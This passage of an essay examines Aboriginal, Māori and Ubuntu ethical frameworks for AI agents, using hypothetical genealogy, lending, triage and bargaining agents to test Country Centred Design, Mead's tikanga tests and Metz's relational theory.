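### Country Centred Design

Angie Abdilla, a palawa-trawlwoolway designer who helped organise the first workshop, continued the work in Australia. Her company, Old Ways, New, had already developed a method called Country Centred Design. In Aboriginal English, Country means land, waters, sky, living things and ancestors as one related whole that people belong to. *Out of the Black Box* (Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes how a group of Aboriginal researchers and practitioners used the method to explore what an Australian Aboriginal AI could be.

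Human-centred design, the usual approach in the technology industry, starts with the needs of a product's users. In The Green List's *Old Ways, New*, Abdilla objects that this approach puts narrow groups of users at the centre of every decision, which often leads to individualistic and economic results. Country Centred Design instead considers the needs of Country first.

If a company wanted to build an agent that buys irrigation water for farms, a human-centred team would interview farmers and might build one that buys whenever the price drops. A Country-centred team would first ask the river's traditional custodians how low the water can run before the fish die. A good human-centred team would probably talk to people downstream as well, but it would still treat the river's level as a limit on what users can have, whereas Country Centred Design treats the river as one of the parties whose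 needs the agent has to meet.

The method has four cycles: culture, research, strategy and technology. In the culture cycle, developers build relationships with the custodians, which takes far longer than a round of user interviews. The custodians then guide the project through their customary authority. Abdilla and colleagues worked under the authority of an Elder, Aunty Bronwyn Penrith.

They also tried to turn ethics into code. They found the 2020 guidelines a good starting point but too general for software engineers, because real protocols are specific. For example, a protocol might govern where a young person looks and directs their voice in the presence of a high-status Elder of the opposite gender. For restricted knowledge, the group suggested "Proof of Aunty", in which software might check for cultural authority, possibly using a blockchain, before releasing anything. With such a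 check, the cream seller's agent could not have opened the recordings until the right person had agreed. Only the community can judge whether the Aunty whose approval the software records was the right one to ask.

Abdilla and colleagues did not develop that idea and turned to kinship rules instead. They imagined a version of the 1996 computer simulation Sugarscape in which the creatures belong to kin groups and territories and follow set cycles for breeding, harvesting and burning. They also ran preliminary trials in which an Aboriginal kinship system guided the "breeding" of algorithms, and found the results encouraging. The trials suggest that programmers can use kinship rules in software, but it was too early for the trials to show whether such software would treat Country any better.

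Gledhill Tucker (2024) describes a workshop that Abdilla led in June 2024, where participants studied Indigenous automated systems alongside current machine learning. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-wrote *Making Kin with the Machines*, set out a larger research programme with Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez in *Abundant Intelligences* (2025). They want to design AI from within Indigenous knowledge systems, which is more ambitious than adding Indigenous data or advisers to existing designs. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) still describe Indigenous-led AI initiatives as nascent.

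### What Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have said

In January 2025, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners and community members, along with allies, met at Macquarie University in Sydney. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the future the participants wanted by 2035. AI systems would recognise Australia's hundreds of distinct Countries, cultures and languages, and would have Indigenous protocols built in as rules. Developers would use a community's data only for a purpose it had agreed to in advance, and its consent would lapse after a set time unless the community renewed it. An expiry date works well for an agent's access to an archive, but much less well for a model that has already learned from the archive's recordings.

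The communiqué acknowledges that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people oppose or distrust AI. Barrowcliffe and colleagues accept that the risks are serious but warn that staying out of AI could widen the digital gap and deprive people of the chance to influence the tools. They list "agentive AI systems" among the subjects that need more debate, so the communiqué has no detailed position on agents. The communiqué comes from a gathering of individuals, and no First Nation adopted it.

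Health workers raised more practical questions. *Artificial intelligence for healthcare in Australian Indigenous communities* (Goodman, Shinners and Mahoney, 2025) reports on four workshops that Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, held between November 2023 and May 2025. The 53 participants included executives, clinicians, researchers and IT staff. Their priorities did not include kinship with machines. One participant asked, "Can you teach it culture?" Participants also asked who would own a dataset, whether one dataset could cover every community, and who would correct an error once an AI system had used it.

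The question about errors is more urgent with agents because a chatbot that reads a wrong diagnosis in a patient's file may repeat it, but an agent might also book the wrong treatment before a nurse notices. The participants called for clear rules on who audits and fixes errors, and for a record of changes that communities can check. Some also worried that waiting for good policies would let other organisations start using AI "for" or "about" them. CSIRO's project did not include patients or the wider community, and Goodman and colleagues describe it as consultation, not formal research.

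The third source is Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), by Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell. Its initial findings come from an online survey with 36 respondents and yarning circles, an Aboriginal form of group conversation, with 22 participants. *Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026) summarises the results as high use of AI but mixed confidence in it. Participants saw possible benefits for language revival and access to services. However, Carlson and Worrell (2026) report in *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* that many are also clearly willing to refuse AI. They connect this distrust with Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

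These numbers are far too small to show what the nearly one million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia think in general. If 36 of them, chosen at random, split evenly on whether to trust AI, the true share who trust it could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds. An online survey about AI is also unlikely to reach a random group. The sources overlap too, because Abdilla, Carlson and Worrell are among the communiqué's named authors. The studies are better evidence of why people distrust AI than of how many people share those reasons.

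### Why mines, water and data centres count

Kite holds that discussions of an AI agent's ethics have to begin with the earth its materials come from, whereas most concern what the agent does with data and accounts. Because AI consists of these materials as well as code, anyone who forms a relationship with it also forms one with the mines and the stones. Abdilla makes a related point in CSIRO's *Indigenous techno ethics*, contrasting people who come from Country with people who believe they have dominion over all things.

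Readers who do not think of stones as ancestors can still accept much of this. The user benefits from an agent, while people who live near the mine, the power station or the data centre bear many of the burdens. Mainstream sets of AI principles increasingly mention sustainability for similar reasons. The Indigenous position differs most in the weight it gives to particular places.

Two data centres could have the same carbon emissions, even if one is cooled with seawater and the other takes water from a river that a people has a duty to look after. They would look the same in carbon accounts. For that people, the second data centre wrongs the river and everyone who depends on it, and planting trees in another state does not put this right.

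By this standard, one of the communiqué's proposals looks weak. Barrowcliffe and colleagues want sustainable design and carbon offsetting to make up for the effects of data centres on Country. Offsetting may help the atmosphere, but it does not restore a drained river or a quarried hill. They do list water and mining among the topics for further debate. *Relational Futures*, in a passage that Bledsoe quotes, calls data centres "deeply entangled with Country".

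The working group's position paper includes an essay by Kite on how to build computer hardware ethically. She bases her method on the steps for building a sweat lodge and proposes questions to ask at every stage. A company that rents computing power can hardly follow the whole method, since it doesn't know which mines its chips came from. But it could find out where its data centre is, whose Country it is on and how much water it uses, and it could choose a smaller model for simple tasks.

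The guidelines' rule of doing no harm, if taken literally, would forbid every computer, because computers need mined materials and all mining does some damage. A more workable rule would let people refuse the extraction of ore or water from their land, or set the terms for it. This would apply free, prior and informed consent to land and water as well as recordings.

### Whether a machine can be kin, or an Elder

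Indigenous writers disagree about whether AI should be accepted as kin, and some of the best evidence is in *Making Kin with the Machines* itself. Pechawis describes a dinner party in early 2018 at which he suggested accepting AI into the circle of kinship. Most of the guests were Native, from several nations, and most of them opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had already been advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology".

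Pechawis also asked Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge and language keeper, who immediately worked out the forms of address. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Goulet would accept an AI as kin with a proviso, noting that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He thought many Cree people would flatly refuse.

Whaanga is warier in his contribution to the 2020 position paper, where he takes up a colleague's question about whether AI is a revolution or "the new colonizer". Colonisers take land, but they also change how people see themselves, through language, schooling and media. He cites a prediction that at least half of the world's languages could die out by the end of the century, and asks whether AI will speed up the loss. He leaves the question open and wants Indigenous people to help shape the technology. His concern weighs against the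 language of kinship, since people may be more easily influenced by a system they have welcomed as a relative than by one they regard as a tool.

The sharpest rejection came from *Relational Futures*. Carlson and Worrell used AI to create an image of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked participants whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example for reconnecting to culture. Participants bluntly asked who such an Elder would speak for and answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell explain that people trust Elders because of their relationships, responsibilities and many years of accountability. In their view, AI cannot carry an obligation or be connected to Country.

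They meant the picture as a provocation, and their article does not say how many participants objected. Participants might have responded better to a plain search tool that led people to recordings of real Elders. But the objection is about authority, so a better picture would not have answered it.

Some participants in the Hawaiʻi workshops had similar worries. The working group's notes record that a virtual relation must do more than look like a loved one, and that Elders might end up talking only to machines. But in the same position paper, Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar, imagines an elder that is part eel and part AI and teaches students in virtual reality how to live more reciprocally. The eel would do some of a human Elder's work without impersonating one.

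A community can accept machines as kin and still reject them as Elders, since a younger sibling belongs to the family without having the authority to teach it. But Carlson and Worrell's argument also counts against treating machines as younger siblings, because siblings have obligations to each other. A supporter of kinship could reply that Hawaiians honour the taro plant as an elder brother even though it makes no promises. But taro feeds people, and no company can suddenly change its character or discontinue it. Carlson and Worrell therefore have the stronger case about the agents that companies now sell. The answer is less clear for an agent that a community builds, runs on its own machines and looks after for years.

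*Relational Futures* recommends clear limits on AI in care and relationships, with humans remaining accountable. An agent that respects such limits could still help someone who wants to reconnect with her culture. It could find out who teaches in her community and when they meet, and help her get there, but it would not answer in an Elder's voice.

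## Māori tests for judging an AI system

A Māori person trying to reconnect with her culture may ask an agent who her ancestors were, not just where to find a teacher. Guidelines on reciprocity or respect are relevant, but they don't give a developer a way to decide how the agent should respond. Sir Hirini Moko Mead, a Māori anthropologist and leader, set out a procedure for such cases, consisting of five tests for judging something new to Māori tradition.

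Mead presents the tests at the end of his book *Tikanga Māori*. Tikanga is Māori customary law and right practice. Karaitiana Taiuru notes in *What is a Māori Data and Emerging Technology Ethicist?* that New Zealand's Supreme Court recognised it in 2022 as part of the common law. Taiuru chairs a Māori advisory panel on AI, according to AI Forum NZ's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko*.

Mead meant the tests for issues such as surrogate motherhood and genetic engineering, on which tikanga offers no ready answer. He stresses that they lead to a Māori position, not the definitive one, so two communities can apply them to the same machine and disagree without either being mistaken. Luke Munn applied the tests to AI in 2023. His analysis is one scholar's reading of another's account of tikanga. Taiuru commented on a draft, but Munn did not write on behalf of any *iwi* (tribe).

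### An agent that answers questions about ancestry

In another hypothetical case, a genealogy company sells an agent that traces Māori ancestry. A customer who was adopted by non-Māori parents types in her birth name. The agent reads land court records, coroners' reports, death notices, public family trees and the websites of *marae*, the meeting grounds of Māori communities. Within an hour it assembles eight generations, with portraits and tribal stories for some of the people, and answers her questions about them. It also keeps what it found so that it can serve the next customer faster.

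The customer has asked for *whakapapa*, the genealogy that connects Māori to each other, to their lands and rivers, and to the spiritual realm. In the past she would probably have visited a *kaitiaki*, or guardian. *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data* (Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai, 2026) explains that a guardian kept this knowledge for a family, often in a book. Guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*, leaves room for judgement, so a guardian could ask who she was, tell her part of the story and keep the rest until the customer knew the family better. Commercial genealogy websites already let people look up whakapapa without a guardian.

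The agent goes further because it links the records itself. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai held two workshops in late 2024 with 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa, a *hapū* (subtribe) on the lower Waikato River, and showed them digital records about their people. One was a coroner's inquiry from the mid-20th century. The file became whakapapa data when participants recognised the surnames, worked out from the ages that some of the people were siblings, and realised that one was the sister of an elder in the room.

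An agent can make some of the same links from names and ages. Blocking every document labelled as genealogy would therefore not be enough, because the agent creates the sensitive information during the task.

### Tapu: what the agent should leave alone

*Tapu* is closer in meaning to "restricted" than to "sacred", a common translation. It applies to people, places and things that custom sets apart. A chief is always tapu, while a place where someone has drowned is tapu only until a ceremony lifts the restriction. The opposite state, *noa*, is ordinary and safe.

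Munn suspects that Mead put the tapu test first because a technology that flagrantly breaches tapu may not deserve further discussion. The dead are highly tapu, and Munn cites Taiuru's objection that facial recognition databases store images of the dead alongside those of the living. Munn allows that the benefits might justify a breach in exceptional cases, and the assessors would then go on to the other tests.

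Taiuru is stricter about generative AI. In a July 2025 talk, *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, Taiuru (2025) presented a policy of never putting tapu knowledge into such a system. This includes photographs of the dead, marae and carvings; whakapapa, including traditional stories, songs and speeches; and any other knowledge that its guardians consider tapu.

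Under that policy the ancestry agent fails, because its whole product is whakapapa. An ordinary privacy review might well approve it, since the records are public and most of the people in the tree are dead. A more modest agent could pass by telling the customer which archives and marae might help her and how to approach them, without opening the records itself. Besides deleting the portraits and the tree, the company that sold the original agent would have to tell the families what it had done and ask their guardians what else was needed, which might include a ceremony.

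### Mauri: harm to life and its surroundings

Mead's second test concerns the risk to *mauri*, the life force of a person, place or thing. His example is a heart transplant from a pig. The operation may save the patient's life but kills the pig, and the heart, which is still alive, keeps some of the pig's mauri. Mead weighs these considerations against each other and does not claim the answer is clear.

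Munn applies the test to AI using the Mauri Model, which researchers developed for judging water quality. Participants rate a project from −2 (it destroys mauri) to +2 (it enhances mauri) at four levels, from the *whānau* (family) to the ecosystem. They multiply each rating by a weight they have chosen and add the results. The weights below come from a 2006 water study, but the ratings are invented.

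| Level | Weight | Agent as sold | Agent that only refers people to guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | 40% | −1 | 0 |
| Hapū | 30% | −2 | +1 |
| Community | 20% | 0 | +1 |
| Whānau | 10% | +2 | +1 |
| Weighted total | | −0.8 | +0.6 |

The agent as sold rates well for the customer's family (whānau), because she has found them. It rates badly for the hapū, which has lost control of its genealogy, and it uses a lot of computing power. But if the assessors reversed the weights, so that the whānau counted for 40 percent and the ecosystem for 10, the same agent would score +0.3 and pass.

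The result can therefore depend on who sets the weights. In the water study, the community and the participants set them. Munn suggests a company could also weight the five tests by their importance to the developer and the users. This seems a mistake, because the developer would then help decide how much tapu matters. A hapū could also reasonably refuse to average the scores at all, since a score of −2 means that mauri has been destroyed.

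The Māori technologist Amber Craig treats data as having mauri, whakapapa and tapu. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports her fear that companies will take Māori data offshore and then sell Māori people accounts of their own whakapapa. The ancestry agent does this. Craig says that people at Papawai Marae are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it on their own land. The genealogy company could make similar amends by giving its collection to the hapū concerned and keeping no copy.

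### Take-utu-ea: putting a breach right

If assessors find a possible breach under the tapu or mauri test, they turn to *take-utu-ea*. The *take* is the wrong, *utu* is the response that the parties agree on, and *ea* is the state in which the matter is settled. In Mead's example, a drug company fails to warn patients about known side effects, accepts responsibility and pays compensation that satisfies the patients.

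This is more demanding than most complaints procedures. Even if a company deletes a file and apologises, the matter is not settled until the people it wronged agree. Munn's possible responses include working more closely with the community, changing the training data, rewriting code and paying compensation. Munn does not expect technology companies to do this voluntarily and wants laws that can compel them.

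Responsibility for the ancestry agent is hard to assign because the company built the product, another firm supplied the model, an archive put the records online, and the customer asked the question. As under OCAP and CARE, the company would need a log and a named person responsible for the agent. To pass this test, it would also have to know whom the agent told and be able to identify the affected families and withdraw the results.

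If the agent has already sent a family's history to 3,000 customers, deleting the data can't undo the breach. The hapū might then accept another remedy, such as money for its own archive or for training young genealogists, but the company could not choose it alone.

### Precedent and principles

For the fourth test, assessors look for an event in Māori tradition that could guide them. One source is *pūrākau*, narratives that carry practical and moral knowledge. In one, Tāne climbs to the heavens to fetch three baskets of knowledge, although his older brother Whiro opposes him. One basket holds knowledge that helps people, another holds ritual, memory and prayer, and the third holds knowledge of evil.

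Taiuru has argued that data is a modern basket of knowledge. Munn takes from the story of the three baskets that Māori should take control of their data, and cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its language recordings to an American company. The story could also support a rule that the baskets be kept separate. An agent that put all three into one searchable index would break this rule, and the company running it would have to take the index apart with help from people who know what belongs in each basket.

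A story can support several lessons, though, and a company could pick the most convenient one. The family guardian with a book is a closer precedent, and harder for a company to interpret to suit itself. An agent could follow it by helping the customer write to the guardian and then waiting for a reply.

Mead's fifth test is a set of principles to use when the other four give too little guidance:

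- *whanaungatanga*: the duties and sense of belonging that come with kinship
- *manaakitanga*: care and hospitality that respect other people's standing
- *mana*: no loss of standing or authority for those involved
- *noa*: introducing something new in a way that lets people get used to it
- *tika*: whether the thing is right, all things considered

The customer's own interests count most here. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai accept that DNA databases and genealogy platforms can reconnect people cut off from their families by adoption. That is a benefit under whanaungatanga, and dismissing it because the agent failed an earlier test would be unkind. But the agent might also read a coroner's report and tell her how her grandfather died before she has met anyone who knew him. That could damage the mana of his children, and the company would then owe them an apology and a chance to correct the account.

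A family tree from the agent would also be a poor substitute for meeting relatives. At the Ngāti Tiipa workshops, elders looking at land court records remembered settlements missing from the records and the families who lived there. One participant said that a *moko kauae*, a woman's chin tattoo, is "just a tattoo" without its story.

Software from Āhau, a Māori company, comes closer to passing these tests. According to Kukutai (2024), families use it to record their ancestry in encrypted databases that they manage themselves, and the company keeps no copy. An agent that worked only inside such a database, for people the family had admitted, could help a newcomer without bypassing the guardian.

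### What Māori institutions ask of government

Anyone with enough knowledge of tikanga can apply Mead's tests, but the tests are voluntary. Māori leaders have also proposed rules for public agencies. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published the *Māori data governance model* by Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023). The model resulted from an agreement between the leaders' group and Stats NZ, the government's statistics agency.

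The model's eight *pou* (pillars) cover the whole life of data, including staff skills, infrastructure, collection, protection, sharing, reuse and classification. Kukutai and colleagues define Māori data as any digital or digitisable information about, from or connected to Māori, including information about places and the environment. Almost everything the ancestry agent reads would qualify. They want Māori, as groups and as individuals, to decide how others use this data, and they recommend investment in a separate data system outside the public sector. If the national archives ran the ancestry agent, the model would give iwi a basis for asking for their records back, but it was not written for private genealogy companies.

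Te Kāhui Raraunga added a framework for AI on 30 October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework includes regular checks for bias, clear accountability and the ability to leave or change a system found to be prejudiced. Te Kāhui Raraunga also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the organisation's lead technician, said that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. She said the aim was "not about restriction, but it's about distinction", meaning that New Zealand could become known for ethical AI.

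Agents would complicate some of these safeguards. A register entry that gave only an algorithm's name would reveal little about an agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the archives and accounts it can open. Leaving a system is also harder once an agent has been answering letters and updating files for a year, because staff may no longer know how to do the work without it.

Public bodies have been slow to adopt even Te Kāhui Raraunga's 2023 model. Taiuru sent information requests to 39 of them and found that 16 had no definition of Māori data and 28 had set aside no staff time for it. Three were trying to use the model, at least in part, while 14 had developed their own frameworks. Taiuru argues that the common Māori data models don't work outside academic publications, because researchers often lead them without being accountable to communities.

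That criticism is only partly fair to this model, because iwi leaders commissioned the work and representatives joined workshops on its design. Low uptake may also reflect a lack of money or interest within government. Taiuru notes that the government's AI strategy does not mention Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The Human Rights Commission has since called for an approach based on the treaty, according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026).

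Iwi also do not yet fully control their own data. Taiuru found that 62 of 85 iwi with their own internet domains hosted both their email and their website content, including membership databases, overseas.

### Taiuru's framework and his warning about agents

Taiuru wrote guidelines for AI in 2020, *Treaty of Waitangi/Te Tiriti and Māori Ethics Guidelines*. His 2026 framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi* (roughly "a person, a puppet, a shadow"), is a tool for Māori communities to evaluate AI systems themselves. They examine how a system collects, stores and uses information, whether it fits tikanga, and whether Māori keep authority over knowledge that came from them. Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), which the outlet says it generated with AI, also reports Taiuru's hopes for language learning, environmental monitoring and services run by iwi.

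A hapū could use this framework to assess the ancestry agent without the company's invitation. But the hapū would still need the company's cooperation to find out what the agent stores, and a bad assessment would not by itself stop anyone from selling the agent.

Taiuru also wrote the October 2025 essay *Risks of AI Agents to Māori*, one of the few Indigenous texts specifically about AI agents. Taiuru (2025) introduced it by comparing AI agents to Captain Cook, his ship and his crew. The essay examines the risks on the basis of Te Tiriti, including data sovereignty, cultural harm and gaps in governance.

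Cook reached New Zealand in 1769 and charted its coasts for Britain. The comparison with Cook suits agents better than chatbots, because an agent also goes out, gathers information and brings it back to whoever sent it. Craig similarly compares today's data collection with the surveys and maps that came before Māori lost land. But Māori can send out agents for their own purposes, which they could not do with the *Endeavour*. Taiuru seems to want this, since his July 2025 principles for Māori sovereignty over AI include a skilled Māori workforce that can deploy agents. Control over the agent, and over where its findings go, therefore matters more than whether Māori use agents.

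### Expert judgement and millions of actions

Mead's tests depend on people who know tikanga well, and critics could object that no group of experts can keep up with AI agents. Suppose the ancestry agent serves 10,000 customers a day and opens 200 documents for each. If a guardian spent five minutes on every document, the company would need more than 20,000 guardians working eight-hour days.

Guardians can use Mead's tests to judge a practice as a whole, so they do not have to check every document separately. They can also label whole collections in advance. Taiuru proposes that people who look after data sort it into tapu and noa, use Mead's tests when in doubt, and allow the use of noa data once it has a label. He points to existing sets of labels, including the National Library's and his own for iwi, hapū and marae. An agent can check a label in a fraction of a second and leave unlabelled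 material alone.

Labels on documents work less well for whakapapa. Ten death notices might each be harmless, but together they could reveal a family that did not want to be found. Tapu can also change, as it does when someone drowns, and an older label would not show the change. Developers would therefore need rules about tasks as well as documents. An agent could, for example, read death notices but would have to stop before combining them into a family tree and let a guardian decide whether it could continue.

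There would still be few guardians for many requests. The government's *Māori data and AI guidance for business*, on data.govt.nz, advises companies to always keep a person in the process and warns that they will struggle to identify all the risks without Māori expertise. Companies that need this expertise should pay for it. Where there are not enough guardians, customers will have to wait, as some First Nations families might if their Nation refused to let software handle their requests.

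### Differences between iwi

New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialects and knowledge systems, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Individuals also disagree: Whitihiko ki te Ao's *AI and te ao Māori* describes a discussion in which Māori speakers who use AI held opposing views, and none claimed to be setting rules. The evidence on whakapapa data comes from 23 members of a single hapū, and even their ideas of what counted as whakapapa data often depended on the context. A developer might conclude there is no Māori standard to follow.

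This objection would be strong against a fixed list of Māori values but is weaker against a procedure. Mead expected communities to reach different positions, and Taiuru treats iwi writing their own data rules as an exercise of *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority. An agent could therefore follow each hapū's own rules, as CARE already expects of outsiders.

The difficulty comes when several hapū have a claim to the same knowledge. A person's last eight generations of ancestors can include as many as 510 people, and some will have descendants in many iwi. One hapū may tell an ancestor's story freely while another restricts it. An agent that always followed the strictest rule would let a single hapū stop the others from sharing their own history, but if it always followed the most permissive rule, restrictions would have little effect.

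It would be better for the agent to share only what each hapū has agreed to release from its records and to leave the other branches blank, even when it could guess the names. The customer would get an incomplete tree and the names of the marae where she could ask about the rest.

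## Ubuntu and other African ethics of community

Whakapapa connects a Māori person to ancestors and kin. In Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa, such connections make someone a person. Its best-known summary is the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, a hermit is still a human being, but personhood is a moral achievement that people gain by living well with others and can lose by treating them badly.

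Individual scholars wrote most of the proposals to apply Ubuntu to AI, whereas chiefs and iwi leaders adopted or commissioned several of the Canadian and Māori texts on AI. The Ubuntu proposals therefore depend more on the strength of their arguments.

### What makes an act wrong

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, has turned the maxim into a moral theory centred on communal relationships. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, describe these as identifying with others and showing solidarity with them. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we" and work together on shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another for the other's sake. Either can occur without the other, since gang members may identify with each other while harming outsiders, and a donor may help strangers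 without sharing in their lives. For Metz, people have dignity because they are capable of relationships that combine both, and an act is wrong when it fails to respect that capacity.

In a hypothetical case, a bank in Durban uses an AI agent to grant and collect small loans. When a borrower is a week late, the agent messages her relatives and asks them to make her pay. Defaults fall from 8 percent to 5 percent, and the bank uses the savings to lend to 300 more people.

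A utilitarian would weigh the benefit to the new borrowers against the shame and the family quarrels, and might well approve of the messages. Someone who thinks in terms of individual rights would ask whether the borrower had consented. She had agreed on page nine of the contract, but her relatives had not. Metz's theory counts against the messages regardless of the total benefit or what she signed, because the bank uses a family's loyalty to collect debts. Gwagwa and colleagues quote Metz's objection that utilitarianism prescribes acts that are immoral in light of beliefs common in African thought.

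Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, contrasts Western ethics, in which people mainly have to respect each other's rights, with Ubuntu, in which they have to actively seek harmony. A bank that stopped the messages would have respected everyone's rights, but under Ubuntu it would also have to find out why the borrower was late and work out a plan with her. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, since many rights theories include duties to help. Under Metz's theory, the borrower also has a complaint of her own, apart from anything her community loses.

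### Who gets a loan

The same agent takes four seconds to refuse a 20,000 rand loan to a woman who sells cooked food at a taxi rank and wants to buy a freezer. Her credit record is short and shows three missed payments, all from the year she paid for her brother's funeral. The agent estimates a 14 percent risk of default, and the bank's limit is 10 percent.

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi would object to more than the possible error. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a notice of his paper of the same name, he regards the harms of automated decisions as violations of relational personhood. He argues that Western philosophers made rationality the mark of a person and that AI developers inherited the idea. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi instead judges conduct by social progress, social harmony and human dignity.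 A system that judges someone from her data points alone separates her from her community, and Mhlambi thinks this weakens both.

The agent counted the food seller's missed payments against her, although she missed them while doing her duty to her family. A lender who followed Mhlambi would consider her together with the people around her. It might look at the twelve years she has paid into a savings club, and it would let borrowers help decide what counts as evidence. Mhlambi accepts that this would take longer, saying in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020) that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

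Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, also calls for a move from rationality to relationality. She draws on Ubuntu, but relies more on Black feminist thought, which treats lived experience as a form of knowledge, and on enactive cognitive science, which holds that people come to know the world by engaging with it and with each other. She asks developers to start from the people whom a system harms most, since they are best placed to recognise the harm. She also wants developers to understand a pattern before they use it to make predictions.

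*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case in which a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears once analysts control for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work. The algorithm's predictions are accurate, so correcting the data would not close the gap. Birhane would have the bank ask why the pattern exists and who gains from acting on it before letting an agent repeat it thousands of times. The bank might conclude that no agent should make the decision.

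Birhane says she offers critique, not solutions, so the lender still has a practical problem. Suppose the bank made a hundred loans of 20,000 rand to applicants like the food seller, and those who defaulted repaid nothing. It would lose about 280,000 rand, which is 80,000 more than it would lose on a hundred applicants at its limit. Shareholders, other borrowers or the state would have to cover the extra loss, and relational ethics gives them a reason to share it but does not reduce it.

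Complaints of this kind are older than machine learning. In *Against Relationality*, a response to Birhane, St. Johns notes that social critics have objected for over a century to the West becoming a mechanised and mathematical society. Birhane cites the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin and the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Her use of these sources counts against presenting her method as purely African, though it has little bearing on whether the method would help the food seller.

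### Who gets treated first

A rural hospital uses an AI agent to read patients' records and symptoms and decide who is seen first. One man has no record because he has never seen a doctor, so the agent has to guess his risk from the records of other people, most of whom live in cities.

Gwagwa and colleagues describe three groups that data serve badly. The uncounted appear in no database, and the unaccounted appear only in part. The discounted are in the databases but have too little money to interest companies or governments. Collecting more data would help people without a record but not the discounted, who already have one.

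Gwagwa and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean better terms for taking part in society. In addition to collecting records from the villages it serves, the hospital would therefore have to involve them in setting the agent's priorities. Gwagwa and colleagues would keep existing principles such as justice and solidarity and use Ubuntu to guide how people apply them. They also concede that an ethic of community is not unique to Africa.

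*Beyond the Algorithm*, on clinical AI in Africa, describes a system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a proven treatment, but ignores the patient's family duties, religion and ability to keep to the treatment. If an agent refers a woman to a specialist 200 kilometres away and nobody else can look after her mother, she may not go. Under Ubuntu, the agent should have asked about her mother's care or sent her to a nurse who would.

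Suppose two patients need the last hospital bed, and one has five children while the other lives alone. *The Ubuntu Way*, a paper on health research, bases respect for people on their membership in a community. Taken literally, this might lead an agent to favour the parent. Metz's theory avoids that result because it bases dignity on the capacity for relationships, which both patients have. A developer would have to choose between these versions before writing rules for the agent.

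Dorine van Norren, a Dutch researcher, would limit the role of AI agents. Frank-Siegel (2022), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu*, quotes her argument that AI lacks *ntu*, or life force. A machine can be intelligent and change a community, but a person also feels and can grow morally. Van Norren worries that robots introduced to help care for children or the elderly will gradually replace people. On her view, an agent could decide the order in which patients are seen, but a nurse would still have to care for them.

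Mhlambi, as Wright summarises him, leaves more room for a machine to gain or lose personhood through its service to a community. A company could abuse this idea by blaming its software for a bad decision. Van Norren's position is safer here because it keeps responsibility with people.

### Bargaining for one person against another

Ubuntu is hardest to reconcile with an agent whose job is to gain an advantage over someone. Suppose a miller in Zambia uses an agent to buy maize from small farmers. The agent works out from one farmer's messages that he needs cash by Friday for his daughter's operation, and it offers him 30 percent below the market price. He accepts. Nobody lied, and the agent did what the miller had asked.

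Van Norren's reading of Ubuntu counts against this deal. She examined the AI principles that COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, produced before the UNESCO Recommendation. Frank-Siegel reports that these principles are generic and, so far, insufficient. Van Norren writes that Ubuntu favours sharing over competition in economic choices, and she cites a proverb that puts another person's life before wealth. The agent would therefore have to offer the farmer a fair price.

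Birhane would begin with the farmer's account of the sale. Gwagwa and colleagues would ask whether farmers had any say in how such agents bargain. In Mhlambi's view, the miller would also harm herself, because profiting from an emergency makes her less of a person.

An agent could still bargain under these rules by ignoring what it knows about the operation and looking for a price at which both sides would want to trade again next season. But if a rival's agent pushes every farmer to the lowest price they will accept, the generous miller may go out of business. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that the basic motive for companies to adopt AI may directly oppose African communitarian values. The miller could act on those values more easily if a cooperative or a regulator set the same rule for every buyer.

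### A Ga prayer and the AI4People principles

African ethics includes much more than Ubuntu. The review *Whose responsibility?* also lists Ujamaa, an ideology of cooperative economics, and Umunna, which centres on family and social systems. In *AI4people*, Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024) worked instead from a ritual of the Ga, who live mainly in and around Accra, Ghana's capital.

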